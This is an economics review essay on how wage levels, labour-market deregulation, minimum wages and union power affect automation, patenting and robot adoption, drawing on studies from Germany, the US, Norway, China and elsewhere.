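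Suppose that a worker on a new machine produces 35 dollars an hour, and that wages and the productivity of new machines both rise by 2% a year. If the wage is 25 dollars when a machine is new, the machine becomes unprofitable after 17 years. At 20 dollars, it lasts for 28. A pay cut from 25 to 20 dollars would therefore let the firm keep its oldest machines for another 11 years. In this example, productivity would grow more slowly while the average machine aged, then return to 2% growth at a permanently lower level. Growth would stay lower for longer only if wages kept falling further behind the productivity of new machines.

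Kleinknecht also argues that workers who expect to stay with a firm have more reason to learn skills that are useful only there, while those who fear dismissal have a reason to hide ways of doing their jobs with less labour. Firms may also need more managers to supervise workers with little loyalty. C. W. M. Naastepad and Servaas Storm found that managers made up a larger share of the workforce in economies with lightly regulated labour markets. These arguments imply that job protection could make automation easier, because secure workers can help introduce a machine without risking their jobs.

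Vergeer and Kleinknecht (2014), in *Do labour market reforms reduce labour productivity growth?*, tested the relationship between real wage growth and productivity growth in 20 OECD countries from 1960 to 2004. They used five-year averages to remove most of the business cycle and allowed for the tendency of less productive countries to catch up with the leader. When real wages grew one percentage point more slowly, output per hour grew 0.35 to 0.46 points more slowly. Their earlier study of 19 countries, *The impact of labor market deregulation on productivity* (2010), found a slowdown of 0.31 to 0.39 points.

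These estimates imply that slower wage growth still lowers the labour share, but by less than it would if productivity didn't respond. Starting from a share of 60%, wage growth that is one percentage point slower would reduce the labour share by about a third of a percentage point a year, instead of 0.6 points.

The 2014 study also found that productivity growth was 0.17 to 0.24 points slower when the labour share was one point lower. Vergeer and Kleinknecht calculate that raising labour shares by about 7 points, to their levels before the 1970s decline, could add 1.4 points to annual productivity growth. This estimate seems too large, because Kleinknecht himself reports that productivity in Europe and Japan still grew by more than 2% a year from the mid-1970s to about 2000, when labour shares were already falling.

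Cause and effect are hard to separate because faster productivity growth also raises wages. Vergeer and Kleinknecht tried to isolate the effect of wages by using values from about ten years earlier to predict current wage growth. This works only if those earlier values affect current productivity growth solely through current wages. That may not be true, since high wages ten years earlier could have led firms to buy machines that they still use.

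The study also can't show how much of the effect comes from automation, because Vergeer and Kleinknecht had no data to separate the effect of replacing machines from the effects of training, trust or demand. They measured wages rather than labour laws, so the link from weaker labour laws to slower productivity growth depends on other studies that connect those laws to lower wages.

### Mainstream objections

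The OECD offered a different explanation in 2003. Lower minimum wages and weaker job protection let firms hire less productive people who would otherwise have been out of work. This lowers average productivity even if no worker becomes less productive and no firm delays buying a machine. Vergeer and Kleinknecht tested this by adding growth in total hours worked to their analysis. They reject the OECD's explanation because the effect of hours was not statistically significant. But their central estimate was large, with 1% more hours lowering productivity by almost 1%, and the data were too imprecise to establish the effect or rule it out. The wage effect stayed at about 0.4 points in this test, but it was significant in only three of five versions, even by a lenient standard.

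Flexible labour markets may also raise productivity by helping workers move from declining firms to growing ones. Sobota and colleagues quote the OECD making this case in 2021. Kleinknecht agrees that job protection can hold back such moves, but thinks the experience and loyalty lost when workers leave matter more. Another argument for flexibility is hold-up, the risk that workers will claim the gains from an investment once a firm has made it. Vergeer and Kleinknecht consider this less important where unions bargain for a whole industry.

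Studies of job protection reach mixed results, partly because they measure different kinds of productivity. Vergeer and Kleinknecht cite work by David Autor, William Kerr and Adriana Kugler, which found that stronger protection in American states increased investment and output per worker but lowered total factor productivity. Firms apparently gave each worker more equipment but used their resources less efficiently. A rise in output per worker is therefore consistent with more automation, but doesn't show that the economy is more innovative. A Social Europe commentary reports that the International Monetary Fund found no improvement in productivity from deregulating labour markets. This is evidence against the promised gains from deregulation, but doesn't show that it does harm.

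Kleinknecht also cites studies of individual firms in Germany and Italy, where those that made the most use of flexible workers after reforms had slower productivity growth. In Germany, the link was strongest where innovation depends on knowledge that employees build up over years. These comparisons don't show whether flexible contracts weakened the firms or struggling firms chose cheaper contracts. His evidence from Japan is even weaker because he infers lower productivity from lower pay. Workers in less secure jobs there earned about 33% less than similar regular employees, but if pay depends on bargaining power, they could have earned less while producing just as much.

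The timing is also ambiguous. Italy reformed its labour market in the late 1990s, and Germany and Japan followed between 2002 and 2005, shortly before or during the slowdown. But American productivity growth slowed at about the same time, half a century after American unions began to shrink. Kleinknecht accepts that the end of the information technology boom explains part of the slowdown, and presents labour-market reform as another cause.

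He also expects the slowdown to partly correct itself. When productivity grows slowly, firms need more workers to increase output, and unemployment falls. Workers can then find other jobs more easily, so their pay can rise even if unions remain weak. Higher pay would give firms a reason to replace old machines again.

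## What patents, labour-market reforms and minimum wages show

Theories of induced innovation predict that expensive labour leads inventors to look for ways of replacing it, but not how strongly they respond. The response is hard to measure because inventions also change wages, and a booming economy can raise both wages and patenting. Researchers can get around these problems by studying machine makers that export. A Swiss firm that sells assembly robots in France, for example, has a reason to pay attention to French wages but is usually too small to affect them.

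Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *Induced Automation Innovation*, compared how thousands of such firms changed their patenting when their customers' wages changed. They also studied Germany's Hartz reforms, which made low-paid labour cheaper and cut support for the unemployed. Their analysis of the reforms is the closest available test of how weaker labour institutions affect automation innovation.

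### How keywords identify automation patents

Patent offices give every patent detailed technology codes, but no group of codes corresponds to automation in machinery, so Hémous and colleagues built their own classification from the wording of patents. They chose eight groups of keywords, mostly from earlier research, including "robot", "numerical control", "3D printer" and "labor". Words like "automatic", which also appears in "automatic transmission", counted only if they occurred at least five times in a patent, or at least twice in the same sentence as a word like "machine" or "welding".

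They searched about 268,000 European patent applications in machinery and calculated the share in each narrow technology category that contained a keyword. They classed a category as automation if its share was in the top 5%, which meant above 48%. They then counted every machinery patent in those categories, anywhere in the world, as an automation patent, whatever its own wording. Inventors can describe the same device in many ways, so one patent's wording is weak evidence, but the combined wording of a hundred or more is good evidence. However, this method misclassifies patents that are unusual for their category.

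The definition is fairly strict. It classifies 9% of the machinery patents as automation, compared with 30% of the same patents under Katja Mann and Lukas Püttmann's method. Their method counts many patents for lifts and printing machines, which run without human help but don't necessarily take over a task that people do.

To check that the patents measure automation, Hémous and colleagues matched them to the American industries that use the machines. Between 1980 and 1998, industries whose machinery relied more on automation patents lost more routine work. In manufacturing, the labour share fell 1.3 percentage points more in industries where the share of automation patents was one point higher, though this is only a correlation across 56 industries.

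### The wages that customers pay

No data show which companies buy each firm's machines, so Hémous and colleagues inferred the firm's markets from its patents. Protecting an invention costs money in every country, and firms usually pay only where they expect to sell. The share of a firm's machinery patents that it protected in each country between 1971 and 1994, adjusted for the size of the economy, gives that country's weight. The wage that the firm's customers pay is then

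customer wage = sum over countries of (country weight × low-skill wage in that country)

The wage data cover 41 countries and include employers' other labour costs. The weights stay fixed, so later wage changes can't affect them. On average, a firm's largest market had a weight of 0.47, and the most important countries were the United States, Germany and Japan.

If American low-skill wages rise by 10% and all countries start from similar pay, the average customer wage rises by 3% for a Swiss machine maker with an American weight of 0.3 and by 1% for one with a weight of 0.1. If wages drive invention, the firm that sells more in America should then file more automation patents. Comparing firms from the same country removes the effect of anything they all face, such as a change in Swiss taxes.

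The sample contains 3,236 firms, which produced more than half of the world's automation inventions in machinery between 1997 and 2011, counting only inventions with patent applications in at least two countries. Hémous and colleagues related these patents to wages two years earlier, because research takes time. Three of their nine main versions give these results:

| Change in patents when customers' wages rise by 1% | All wages | All wages, comparing firms from the same country | Foreign wages only |
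|---|---|---|---|
| Automation patents, low-skill wages rise | +3.0% | +2.2% | +4.2% |
| Automation patents, high-skill wages rise | −2.2% | −2.8% | −4.5% |
| Automation patents, both rise | +0.7% | −0.6% | −0.3% |
| Other machinery patents, low-skill wages rise | +0.9% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

Across all nine versions, a 1% rise in low-skill wages led to between 2% and 5% more automation patents. Higher pay for skilled workers had the opposite effect, presumably because firms need engineers and technicians to program, run and maintain automated machines.

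The last row serves as a placebo test. If a foreign boom had raised both wages and orders for machines, machine makers would have invented more of everything, including machines that use less energy or break down less often. But the same firms' other machinery patents responded much less, and the effect was statistically significant in only one of the nine versions. The estimates are not precise enough to show that this effect is zero, but they make it unlikely that a general boom explains the result for automation.

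The wage effect could still partly reflect booms in industries that employ many low-skilled workers, since these industries also buy automated machines. Hémous and colleagues allowed for the size of such industries in each market, and the effect hardly changed. To check whether chance could explain their results, they also repeated the analysis 4,000 times, giving each country another country's economic history (Germany might get Canada's, for example). In eight of the nine versions of the analysis, fewer than 10% of these scrambled runs produced a wage effect as strong as the real one.

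The third row of the table may matter most for bargaining power. If weaker bargaining power cut everyone's pay by the same percentage, the two effects would nearly cancel in these three versions, and inventors would produce about as much automation as before. In the other six versions, a 1% rise in all wages has a combined effect of between 0.1% and 2.4%. Weaker bargaining power should therefore reduce automation innovation mainly when it widens the gap between low and high pay. Weaker minimum wages clearly widen it, and weaker unions probably do too where unions had narrowed pay differences.

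### From patents to the labour share

Inventors build on each other's work, so the effect of a wage change can grow over time. Hémous and colleagues simulated a permanent 10% fall in high-skill pay relative to low-skill pay. In the simulation, automation's share of machinery patents between 1997 and 2011 rose by an average of 4.3 percentage points, more than half of which came from firms learning from other inventors. Combined with the 1.3-point link across American industries, this increase would lower the manufacturing labour share by an extra 5.6 points a decade. The actual decline between 1980 and 1998 was 5.2 points a decade.

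If low-skilled workers' relative pay falls instead, the same calculation implies slower automation and a large benefit to the labour share. But Hémous and colleagues warn against treating the simulation as a forecast. More automation would raise skilled workers' relative pay, which would weaken the incentive to automate further. The calculation also leaves out the direct effect of lower pay on the labour share. The link between automation and the labour share comes from comparing industries, so it may overstate the effect on a whole economy if workers move to industries that automate less.

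### The Hartz reforms

The Hartz reforms took effect in Germany between January 2003 and January 2005. The government wanted to reduce unemployment and make the labour market more flexible. Only some of the changes weakened workers' position in wage bargaining:

| Change | Why labour became cheaper or easier to hire | Likely effect on workers' bargaining position |
|---|---|---|
| Lower benefits for the long-term unemployed | People accept jobs at lower pay | Weaker, because the outside option (b) falls |
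| Fewer rules on temporary work | Firms can hire without a long commitment | Weaker, because firms can replace staff more easily |
| Wage subsidies for people who struggle to find work | The state covers part of the wage | Little direct effect |
| Lower or no social contributions on low-paid jobs | Firms and workers pay less on top of the wage | Little direct effect |
| Reformed employment agencies | Vacancies fill faster | Possibly stronger, if workers also find jobs faster |

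From 2003, low-skill labour costs in Germany stopped growing, while high-skill costs kept rising. By 2008, low-skill pay had fallen 12.3% relative to high-skill pay, compared with the rest of the world.

If wages affect what firms invent, foreign firms that sold a lot in Germany should have shifted their inventions away from automation after the reforms. Hémous and colleagues left out German firms because the reforms also affected them directly, for instance by changing their own labour costs. The reforms would affect a Japanese machine maker mainly through its German customers.

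Among 2,156 foreign firms, those with more exposure to Germany had been slightly increasing their automation patents between 1999 and 2004, relative to other firms. After 2005 the trend reversed. By 2010, a firm with a German weight of 0.1, about the average, had seen a 27.1% smaller increase in automation patents since 2005 than a firm that didn't sell there. (The estimate is in logarithms, so the difference is about 24% as an ordinary percentage.)

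The reversal was specific to automation, as the theory predicts, so a general loss of interest in selling machines to Germany does not explain it. Hémous and colleagues compared automation patents with other machinery patents, at firms with more and less exposure to Germany, before and after 2005. Before 2005, automation patents at a firm with a German weight of 0.1 gained about 4.6% a year relative to its other machinery patents, compared with a firm with no German exposure. Between 2005 and 2010, they lost about 6.4% a year on the same measure.

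The size of the effect is harder to explain. For a firm with a German weight of 0.1, a 12.3% fall in relative pay in Germany would lower customers' average relative wage by only about 1.2%. With an elasticity of 2.5, that implies about 3% fewer automation patents, and the measured response is eight or nine times as large. Hémous and colleagues consider the response consistent with their main estimates because a 12.3% fall implies about 31% fewer patents, but that prediction seems to fit only a firm that sells exclusively in Germany.

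Machine makers may have expected the reforms to hold down German pay for decades, or to make workers easier to find, which would weaken the incentive to automate even if wages stayed the same. Other changes in those years may also have reduced German demand for automation, and the earlier rise in patents might have ended without the reforms. The reforms are therefore much better evidence about the direction of the effect than about its size.

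The gap between firms with more and less exposure to Germany began to narrow in 2010. Hémous and colleagues suggest that the reforms may have had only a temporary effect on invention, or that the recession after 2008 disrupted the pattern.

The study also can't separate the effect of bargaining power from the effects of other things that changed. Economists credit the reforms with drawing more people into work, matching them to jobs faster and lowering labour costs. A subsidy that makes a worker cheaper to employ without reducing take-home pay should discourage automation just as a pay cut does, but the two would affect workers' incomes very differently. The study doesn't measure how the reforms changed the German labour share or how many machines German firms bought.

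### Minimum wages and robots

Researchers can directly measure the strength of one labour institution, the minimum wage. When Hémous and colleagues used minimum wages in place of low-skill wages in their analysis of 22 countries, they found that a 1% higher minimum led to about 2% more automation patents. The result was less certain when they used only foreign minimum wages. For some countries without a legal minimum, they used the lowest rates that unions and employers had agreed for an industry, so part of the evidence concerns collective bargaining.

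Minimum wages also affect robot adoption. Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, linked customs records of imported robots to American census data for 1992 to 2021. They found that a 10% higher minimum wage raised a manufacturing plant's likelihood of adopting robots by about 8% of the average adoption rate. If 10 plants in 10,000 normally started using robots in a given period, the higher minimum wage would raise the number to about 10.8.

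States that raise their minimum wage also differ from other states in many ways. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared plants in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border, which have similar local economies but different minimum wages. They found an increase of 8.4%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*. The sample covered roughly 240,000 single-plant firms. It excluded companies with several plants, such as the large car makers, and robots bought from American suppliers would not appear in the import records.

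The response to minimum wages is much weaker than that of patents to low-skill wages, perhaps because most factory workers earn more than the minimum. A 10% rise in the minimum wage might raise average factory pay by far less than 10%.

In these results, a higher minimum wage increases robot adoption. It could have reduced adoption if most American factories had strong monopsony power, so the ordinary cost effect seems to be stronger, at least in these plants.

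Fan, Hu and Tang (2021), in *Labor costs and the adoption of robots in China*, compared neighbouring Chinese cities on opposite sides of provincial borders. They found that minimum wages had almost no effect on robot adoption between 2004 and 2007, but that between 2008 and 2012 a 10% higher minimum wage raised the probability that a firm adopted robots by 0.11 percentage points. The threshold model offers a possible explanation. A modest pay rise would not have changed a firm's choice while workers were still much cheaper than robots, but it could do so once wages had risen and robots had become cheaper.

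Freeman, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The cause and consequence of robot adoption in China*, also found that minimum wages increased robot adoption, especially in large firms and in industries with much routine work. They report that firms that bought robots later employed more people and produced more per worker. Buying robots therefore need not reduce a firm's own employment, although its competitors may lose jobs.

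Lichtenberg describes similar findings from Turkey and Germany. After Turkey raised its minimum wage by 33.5% in 2016, medium-sized and large firms used more robots. When Germany introduced a national minimum wage in 2015, the plants most likely to adopt robots were those with many workers doing simple, routine manual work.

None of these estimates shows what happened to the labour share, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues didn't measure employment. Their co-author Robert Seamans told NYU Stern in *Minimum Wage Hikes Accelerate the Robot Revolution* that the research "does not imply that minimum wages are inherently harmful".

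### Workers in automatable jobs

Lordan and Neumark (2018), in *People versus machines*, looked at the workers instead of the machines. They used American survey data from 1980 to 2015 on people with no more than a high school education. To identify automatable jobs, they scored each occupation by

routine intensity = ln(routine tasks) − ln(manual tasks) − ln(abstract tasks)

Routine tasks follow a fixed sequence that a machine could repeat. Manual tasks, such as driving a taxi, are less predictable, and abstract tasks require judgement. Occupations with scores in the top third counted as automatable and made up about 30% of low-skilled employment overall and 41% in manufacturing.

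A 10% higher minimum wage reduced the automatable share of low-skilled jobs by 1%, for example from 30% to 29.7%. In manufacturing the reduction was 1.8%, from 41% to about 40.3%. Losses were larger than average among some groups, particularly older factory workers, women and black workers. After a minimum wage rise, low-skilled people in automatable jobs were more likely to be out of work in the following period. Lordan and Neumark also found some evidence of better opportunities for higher-skilled workers in the same industries, who may install or maintain the machines.

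Lordan and Neumark did not measure the use of machines, so some of these jobs may have disappeared for other reasons. A firm facing a higher minimum wage could move routine work abroad, or raise its prices and lose customers. But the losses were concentrated in work that machines can do, and in manufacturing they fit separate evidence that plants bought more robots.

### When the number of workers changes

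Labour can also become scarcer or more plentiful without any change in labour law. In the 1990s, Germany assigned ethnic German immigrants from Eastern Europe to particular regions, so they couldn't settle wherever jobs were best. Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler (2024), in *Labor supply and automation innovation*, used this policy to compare 127 labour-market regions. Most of the newcomers took low-skilled work. Where they increased the low-skilled workforce by 10%, automation's share of local patents fell by 3.3 percentage points, equivalent to about 2.5 fewer automation patents a year in an average region. The number of other patents hardly changed.

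The Hartz reforms' effect on automation was limited to regions where firms had trouble finding workers. German labour-market rules kept wages fairly rigid, and the effect came through higher employment rather than lower wages. A firm that can't fill its vacancies may automate even if the official wage stays the same. These findings support the idea that the reforms discouraged automation partly by making workers easier to find.

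American farms had the opposite experience when the Bracero programme ended at the close of 1964. The programme had brought in Mexican workers, who did about 11% of seasonal farm work. San (2023), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, compared crops that relied on them to different degrees, from lettuce, where foreign workers did 55% of the seasonal work, to tobacco, where they did 2%. San found that inventors then patented more harvesting technology for the crops that had lost the most workers. The increase began almost immediately and was still visible more than 15 years later. But farm values fell in the more affected counties of the states that had used the programme, so the new machines didn't fully make up for the lost labour.

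### Can the results be reversed?

Most of the evidence on wages concerns increases, whereas weaker bargaining power means lower pay or slower pay growth. In their main estimates, Hémous and colleagues use wages both above and below their usual path, but they assume, without testing it, that a fall has an equal and opposite effect to a rise. Studies of minimum wages have a similar limit because governments rarely cut the legal rate, although inflation can slowly reduce its real value.

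A fall in pay should affect robot adoption more slowly than a rise, because firms tend to keep the robots they already own. Applied in reverse, the American estimate implies that a 10% lower minimum wage would reduce the number of plants adopting robots by about 8%, but the number of robots in use might not fall by as much, or at all.

Inventions last even longer than robots, so the stock of usable machines can keep growing even when weaker bargaining power slows invention. Suppose that inventors patent 100 new automation devices a year, and that a fall in pay cuts this to 75 for five years. Firms would then have 375 additional devices to choose from instead of 500. This continued growth may help explain why automation kept spreading while unions declined.

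The few studies of cheaper or more plentiful labour find less automation innovation, as we would expect if scarce or expensive labour encourages it. But the effect seems to fade. The fall in automation patents in Germany's regions was largest in the fourth year and then gradually disappeared, and the Hartz effect weakened after 2010. The response to the loss of Mexican farm workers lasted much longer. Scarce labour may affect invention for longer than plentiful labour does, but three cases from such different settings aren't enough to establish this.

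### From machinery to AI and office work

Nearly all of this evidence comes from factories and farms. One exception is *Minimum Wage Hikes and Technology Adoption*, which compares the information technology budgets of American workplaces in neighbouring counties across state borders. After a large rise in the state minimum wage, these budgets grew by 0.5% of revenue relative to those across the border. The increase was about 22% of the average budget, or between $10,328 and $66,808 a year for an average workplace. Employment fell slightly, and fell more where employers had a stronger reason to automate. Information technology spending also includes software that helps people work, so only part of the increase is likely to be automation.

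Lordan and Neumark also cite Aaronson and Phelan, who found that minimum wage rises between 1999 and 2009 reduced low-wage employment in jobs with routine mental tasks, but not in jobs with routine manual ones. Wage pressure can thus affect work that software does as well as work that robots do.

AI may change how skilled workers' wages affect automation. In machinery, expensive skilled labour discourages automation because skilled people run the machines. AI can do some skilled work, so high pay for programmers or lawyers could encourage its development. Hémous and colleagues suggest studying whether rising high-skill wages helped bring about recent AI, but their patent data end years before it appeared. If high pay does encourage AI, a general loss of bargaining power would no longer have two opposing effects on automation innovation, because lower pay for skilled workers would reduce the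 incentive to automate, just as lower pay for less-skilled workers does.

The response may be weaker for AI, however. A general AI model serves customers in many occupations, so lower pay in any one of them should matter less to its developer than lower pay for welders matters to a company that designs welding robots.

The early evidence on adoption compares occupations rather than tracking changes in pay. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) uses the settings that people on the software-sharing site GitHub write for AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision. Use of agents was higher in better-paid occupations, as the wage threshold predicts. But it depended more on whether current AI tools could handle the occupation's tasks, and the link with pay was weaker after accounting for this. Among occupations with the most educated workers, use fell as pay rose. GitHub users are also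 very different from typical office workers.

San draws a different implication for AI from the history of farm machinery, which is that automation slows itself down by weakening workers. If AI puts people out of work, more of them will compete for the remaining jobs, making labour cheaper or more plentiful. That would reduce the incentive to develop further AI. The effect may be small for tasks where AI is already far cheaper than people.

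## What happens when unions lose their say over new technology

Unions bargain over new technology as well as wages. A contract may ban a machine, set how many people must work alongside it, or require notice, retraining or severance pay before anyone loses a job to it. These terms raise the cost of changing the workforce, which economists call an adjustment cost. When a union weakens, wages can fall, which discourages automation, but adjustment costs can also fall, which encourages it.

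### Wage cost against adjustment cost

Suppose that a machine costs M dollars an hour and could do a worker's whole job. The union contract obliges the firm to keep paying people for a fraction s of the hours that the machine replaces. Severance pay adds d dollars an hour, once the firm has spread it over the period in which it wants to recover the money. The firm then automates only if

M < (1 − s)w − d

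A severance payment of 20,000 dollars, recovered over five years of 2,000 working hours each, adds 2 dollars an hour. Now let the union lose its influence, so that the wage falls from 25 dollars to 20 and all its other terms disappear:

| Union's terms at a wage of 25 | Highest machine cost at which the firm automates | The same after the union weakens | Effect on automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only | 25.00 | 20.00 | Less |
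| Severance of 20,000 dollars | 23.00 | 20.00 | Less |
| Staffing rule that keeps a quarter of the hours | 18.75 | 20.00 | More |
| Veto, which the union uses | None | 20.00 | More |

When a union weakens, automation becomes more attractive if the adjustment cost falls by more than the wage does. Losing the staffing rule saves an automating firm 6.25 dollars an hour, while the wage falls by 5 dollars, so a machine that costs 19 dollars an hour becomes worth buying only once the union is weak.

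The wage hardly affects whether a firm buys a very cheap machine. A firm would buy a machine that costs 2 dollars an hour whether the wage was 25 dollars or 20, and only a veto or a staffing rule that kept more than 92% of the workers' hours would stop it. As machines get cheaper, the union's say over technology therefore matters more for automation than the pay it wins.

In a model by the economist Kjell Erik Lommerud, firms have more reason to adopt new technology when job protection weakens and when the reservation wage, the lowest pay that workers will accept, rises. But if the union can influence the choice of technology, weaker job protection also makes the union resist more strongly, because its members have more to lose. Removing job protection while leaving the union its veto could therefore slow automation.

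### Which unions resist machines

A veto matters only if the union wants to use it. Lommerud, Meland and Straume (2006) show in *Globalisation and union opposition to technological change* that it is rational for a union to oppose labour-saving technology when it cares more about jobs than pay and labour demand is inelastic, meaning that lower labour costs would create few new jobs. In the model in *Union Effects on Product and Technological Innovation* (Bryson and Dale-Olsen, 2021), unions prefer new products to labour-saving production methods.

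Parker (2022), in *Adapt or Resist?*, argues that the mix of occupations in a union determines how it responds to new technology. In a craft union, whose members all do similar work, a machine that threatens one member's job threatens nearly all of their jobs. In an industrial union, which represents many occupations at the same employer, most members keep their jobs and may gain from a more profitable firm. Its leaders also risk less by accepting the machine, because the members who lose most will leave the union.

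Parker tests this on two cases from the United States between 1950 and 1975. New York's newspaper typographers kept automation out for more than a decade, while the big industrial unions cautiously accepted it. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but more recent disputes fit the pattern. Dockworkers in Rotterdam went on strike in January 2016 and let automation proceed only after employers guaranteed their jobs into 2020. In Las Vegas, a union of cooks, cleaners, porters and bar staff had authority to strike in 2018 but settled for retraining and advance notice.

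Some unions want new machines. Skedinger (2025), in *Comment on Harald Dale-Olsen*, quotes Göran Johansson, a Swedish metalworkers' representative: "I am not afraid of new technology, I am afraid of old technology". If such a union weakened, the firm would gain little freedom to automate, and the effect of lower wages would probably dominate.

### Right-to-work laws

American right-to-work laws weaken unions without directly changing any rule about technology. A union must represent every worker its contract covers, and in most states without such a law, all those workers have to help fund the union. A right-to-work law lets them get the benefits without paying, which leaves the union less money to organise new workplaces, and presumably also to negotiate over technology and enforce the agreements it reaches.

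*Right-to-Work Laws, Unionization, and Wage Setting* (Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd, 2022) compares five states that adopted right-to-work laws between 2011 and 2017 with states that never did. The laws reduced the share of workers with union coverage by 1.9 percentage points on average, and by 4 points after five years. Wages fell by about 1.2%. These estimates are fragile because only five states changed their laws and much of the effect comes from Wisconsin's public sector, where the same legislation also restricted unions in other ways.

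Fortin and colleagues therefore compared industries across all states. Right-to-work laws should matter most in construction, education and public administration, which are heavily unionised in states without these laws. In right-to-work states, union coverage in these three industries was about 20 percentage points lower than in other states, and wages were about 7.5% lower, after subtracting the corresponding gaps in industries with few union members. The comparison assumes that pay differences between industries would otherwise be the same in every state.

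The wage effect is more than twice what the usual pay gap between union and non-union workers would predict. Non-union employers may also pay less once they no longer fear that their staff will unionise. A right-to-work law could therefore lower wages even at firms that never had a union contract restricting machines. At these firms, the law would affect automation only through wages.

No credible causal study appears to have measured the effect of right-to-work laws on automation. The laws are also poorly suited to studying it, since they had their largest effects in schools, government offices and building sites, while most robots are in factories. The nearest evidence is *The economic impact of right-to-work laws*, by Chava, Danis and Hsu. After the laws passed, unionised workers' wages fell, and firms increased both investment and employment. Labour-intensive firms ended up with more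 labour relative to their assets, which suggests that cheaper labour mattered more to them than greater freedom to replace it. But assets include buildings as well as machines, so a firm could have become more labour-intensive overall while automating some jobs.

Researchers may now be able to test the effects of repealing a right-to-work law, because Michigan's repeal took effect in 2024. No state has adopted a right-to-work law since 2017, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that opposes such laws.

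### Employee representation and robots in Europe

Many European employees have a say at their workplace through elected works councils as well as unions. If giving employees a say mainly raised adjustment costs, workplaces with works councils or unions should use fewer robots.

Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2020), in *Robots and Worker Voice*, found the opposite in a 2019 survey of managers at more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 countries. About 7% of all workplaces used robots, compared with 12% of those with a union, works council or similar body. Much of this gap arises because large workplaces are more likely to have both robots and employee representation. After allowing for size, industry, country and the make-up of the workforce, workplaces with employee representation were 1.4 percentage points more likely to use robots, a difference equal to about a fifth of the average rate. The difference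 was 3.8 points for software that analyses data to improve production or services.

In Presidente's comparison of countries, those with stronger labour institutions also have more robots, which he attributes to hold-up and high wages. Belloc and colleagues doubt that wages explain the link they found between employee representation and robots, because it appeared only where unions and employers set pay mostly for whole industries or regions, which leaves a works council little influence over pay. Neither a history of strikes nor employees' influence over dismissals explained the link.

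But the link disappeared when Belloc and colleagues allowed for employees' influence over training, working hours and the organisation of work. They suggest that representatives make robots easier to introduce by arranging retraining and redesigning jobs, which reduces resistance. Representatives may also push for robots to do dangerous or unpleasant work. If so, employee representation makes it easier for firms to adjust, and removing it could slow automation even if wages stayed the same.

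The survey covers workplaces at a single point in time, so it can't establish that representation came before automation. Well-managed firms might both buy robots and consult their staff. To address this, Belloc and colleagues used industry-wide or national wage agreements to predict which workplaces had representation. This method implies an effect of about 14 percentage points, ten times the original estimate. Such a large increase is a reason to doubt the result, because these agreements may also raise wages and so encourage automation directly.

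In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) combined German employment records with information on which plants installed robots, which let them follow the same workers before and after robots arrived. They found that workers were less likely to leave or lose their jobs during automation if their plant had a works council. The councils didn't hinder robot adoption, and plants with councils bought higher-quality robots and trained more workers. This suggests that if German workers lost their councils, firms would not buy many more robots but would dismiss more people when they automated.

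The councils made less difference where labour was scarce, since firms there had their own reasons to keep experienced staff. They also protected the workers most exposed to automation from wage losses, while employees outside production gained less than they would have without a council.

Consultation can still lead to technology that employees wouldn't welcome. Using the firm sizes above which European rules on representation apply, Gabriel Burdin and co-authors found that employee representation also increases the use of digital monitoring. Employers may rely more on monitoring when representatives limit other ways of enforcing discipline.

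### Norway's tax break for union members

A tax change in Norway came closer to an experiment. Between 2002 and 2010, the government quadrupled the cap on union fees that workers could deduct from their taxable income. This made membership cheaper mainly for workers whose fees had been above the old cap, so union density rose more in some firms than in others for reasons unrelated to the firms' technology.

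Kostøl and Svarstad (2023), in *Trade Unions and the Process of Technological Change*, used changes in this tax rule to study which occupations workplaces employed between 2000 and 2014. Unions raised routine workers' relative pay, which reduced firms' relative demand for them, as the wage effect predicts. But unions also influenced demand for routine workers at given relative wages. Kostøl and Svarstad see some support for theories in which unions make firms employ a different number of workers than the firms would choose at the agreed wage. They infer technological change from the mix of occupations and do not count machines.

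Dodini, Stansbury and Willén (2023), in *How Do Firms Respond to Unions?*, followed firms' spending after the same tax change. At the average manufacturer, a one-percentage-point increase in union density raised pay per worker and employment by about 1% each, and capital spending by 0.9%. Firms barely substituted capital for labour. Dodini and colleagues attribute the growth in jobs to employers' monopsony power, which a union pay rate can offset, as a minimum wage can. Larger, more unionised firms also took business from smaller ones and passed their higher costs on to customers.

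These results imply that weaker unions would lead Norwegian manufacturers to use less labour and less capital, with little change in the ratio between them. But in the private sector as a whole, where firms have less power over wages and prices, stronger unions reduced employment. Even in manufacturing, the labour share of value added did not rise with union density, because the extra revenue from higher prices was at least as large as the extra pay.

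### Who bears the adjustment

A firm that finds layoffs expensive can still shrink its workforce by not replacing people who retire. Huetsch (2024), in *Technological Change and Unions*, argues that unions therefore shift the burden of automation from older workers to young people looking for their first jobs. Unions may even speed up the loss of jobs, because a firm that expects to automate in ten years can avoid layoffs then by hiring fewer people now.

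Huetsch compared routine manual jobs, such as assembly work, across American metropolitan areas after 1980. During the 1980s, these jobs' share of employment fell by about 2.5 percentage points more in an area at the 90th percentile of unionisation than in one at the 10th, where the unionisation rate was 29 points lower. That difference equalled 40% of the average decline. By 2019 most of it had gone, because the decline in less unionised areas had caught up.

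Young workers bore more of the early losses. In the highly unionised area, the share of routine manual workers under 30 fell by an extra 4 percentage points in the 1980s. Their pay also fell by about 9 percentage points relative to that of workers over 50, but this effect had disappeared by 2010. In Huetsch's model of these changes, strong unions reduce older workers' losses from automation by up to 4% of their lifetime consumption and increase new entrants' losses by up to 2%. The effect on entrants is smaller because they can still choose another occupation.

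Huetsch mainly measures unionisation using data from 1995 to 2005, after the 1980s job losses he is trying to explain, though his results hold with measures going back to 1986. Highly unionised areas also had more of the heavy industry that struggled in the 1980s. He adjusts for each area's mix of industries, but plants in the same industry could still have differed in ways that affected hiring.

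Other studies find a similar division between insiders and newcomers. *Unions and Automation Risk* uses data on individual workplaces and finds that automation can increase hiring of junior and unskilled production workers, but not in unionised workplaces. *Robots and Unions* (Haapanala, Marx and Parolin, 2022) compares 27 European countries and the United States between 1998 and 2019. It finds that as robots spread in countries with strong unions, young and less-educated people lost ground in industrial employment, while university graduates gained.

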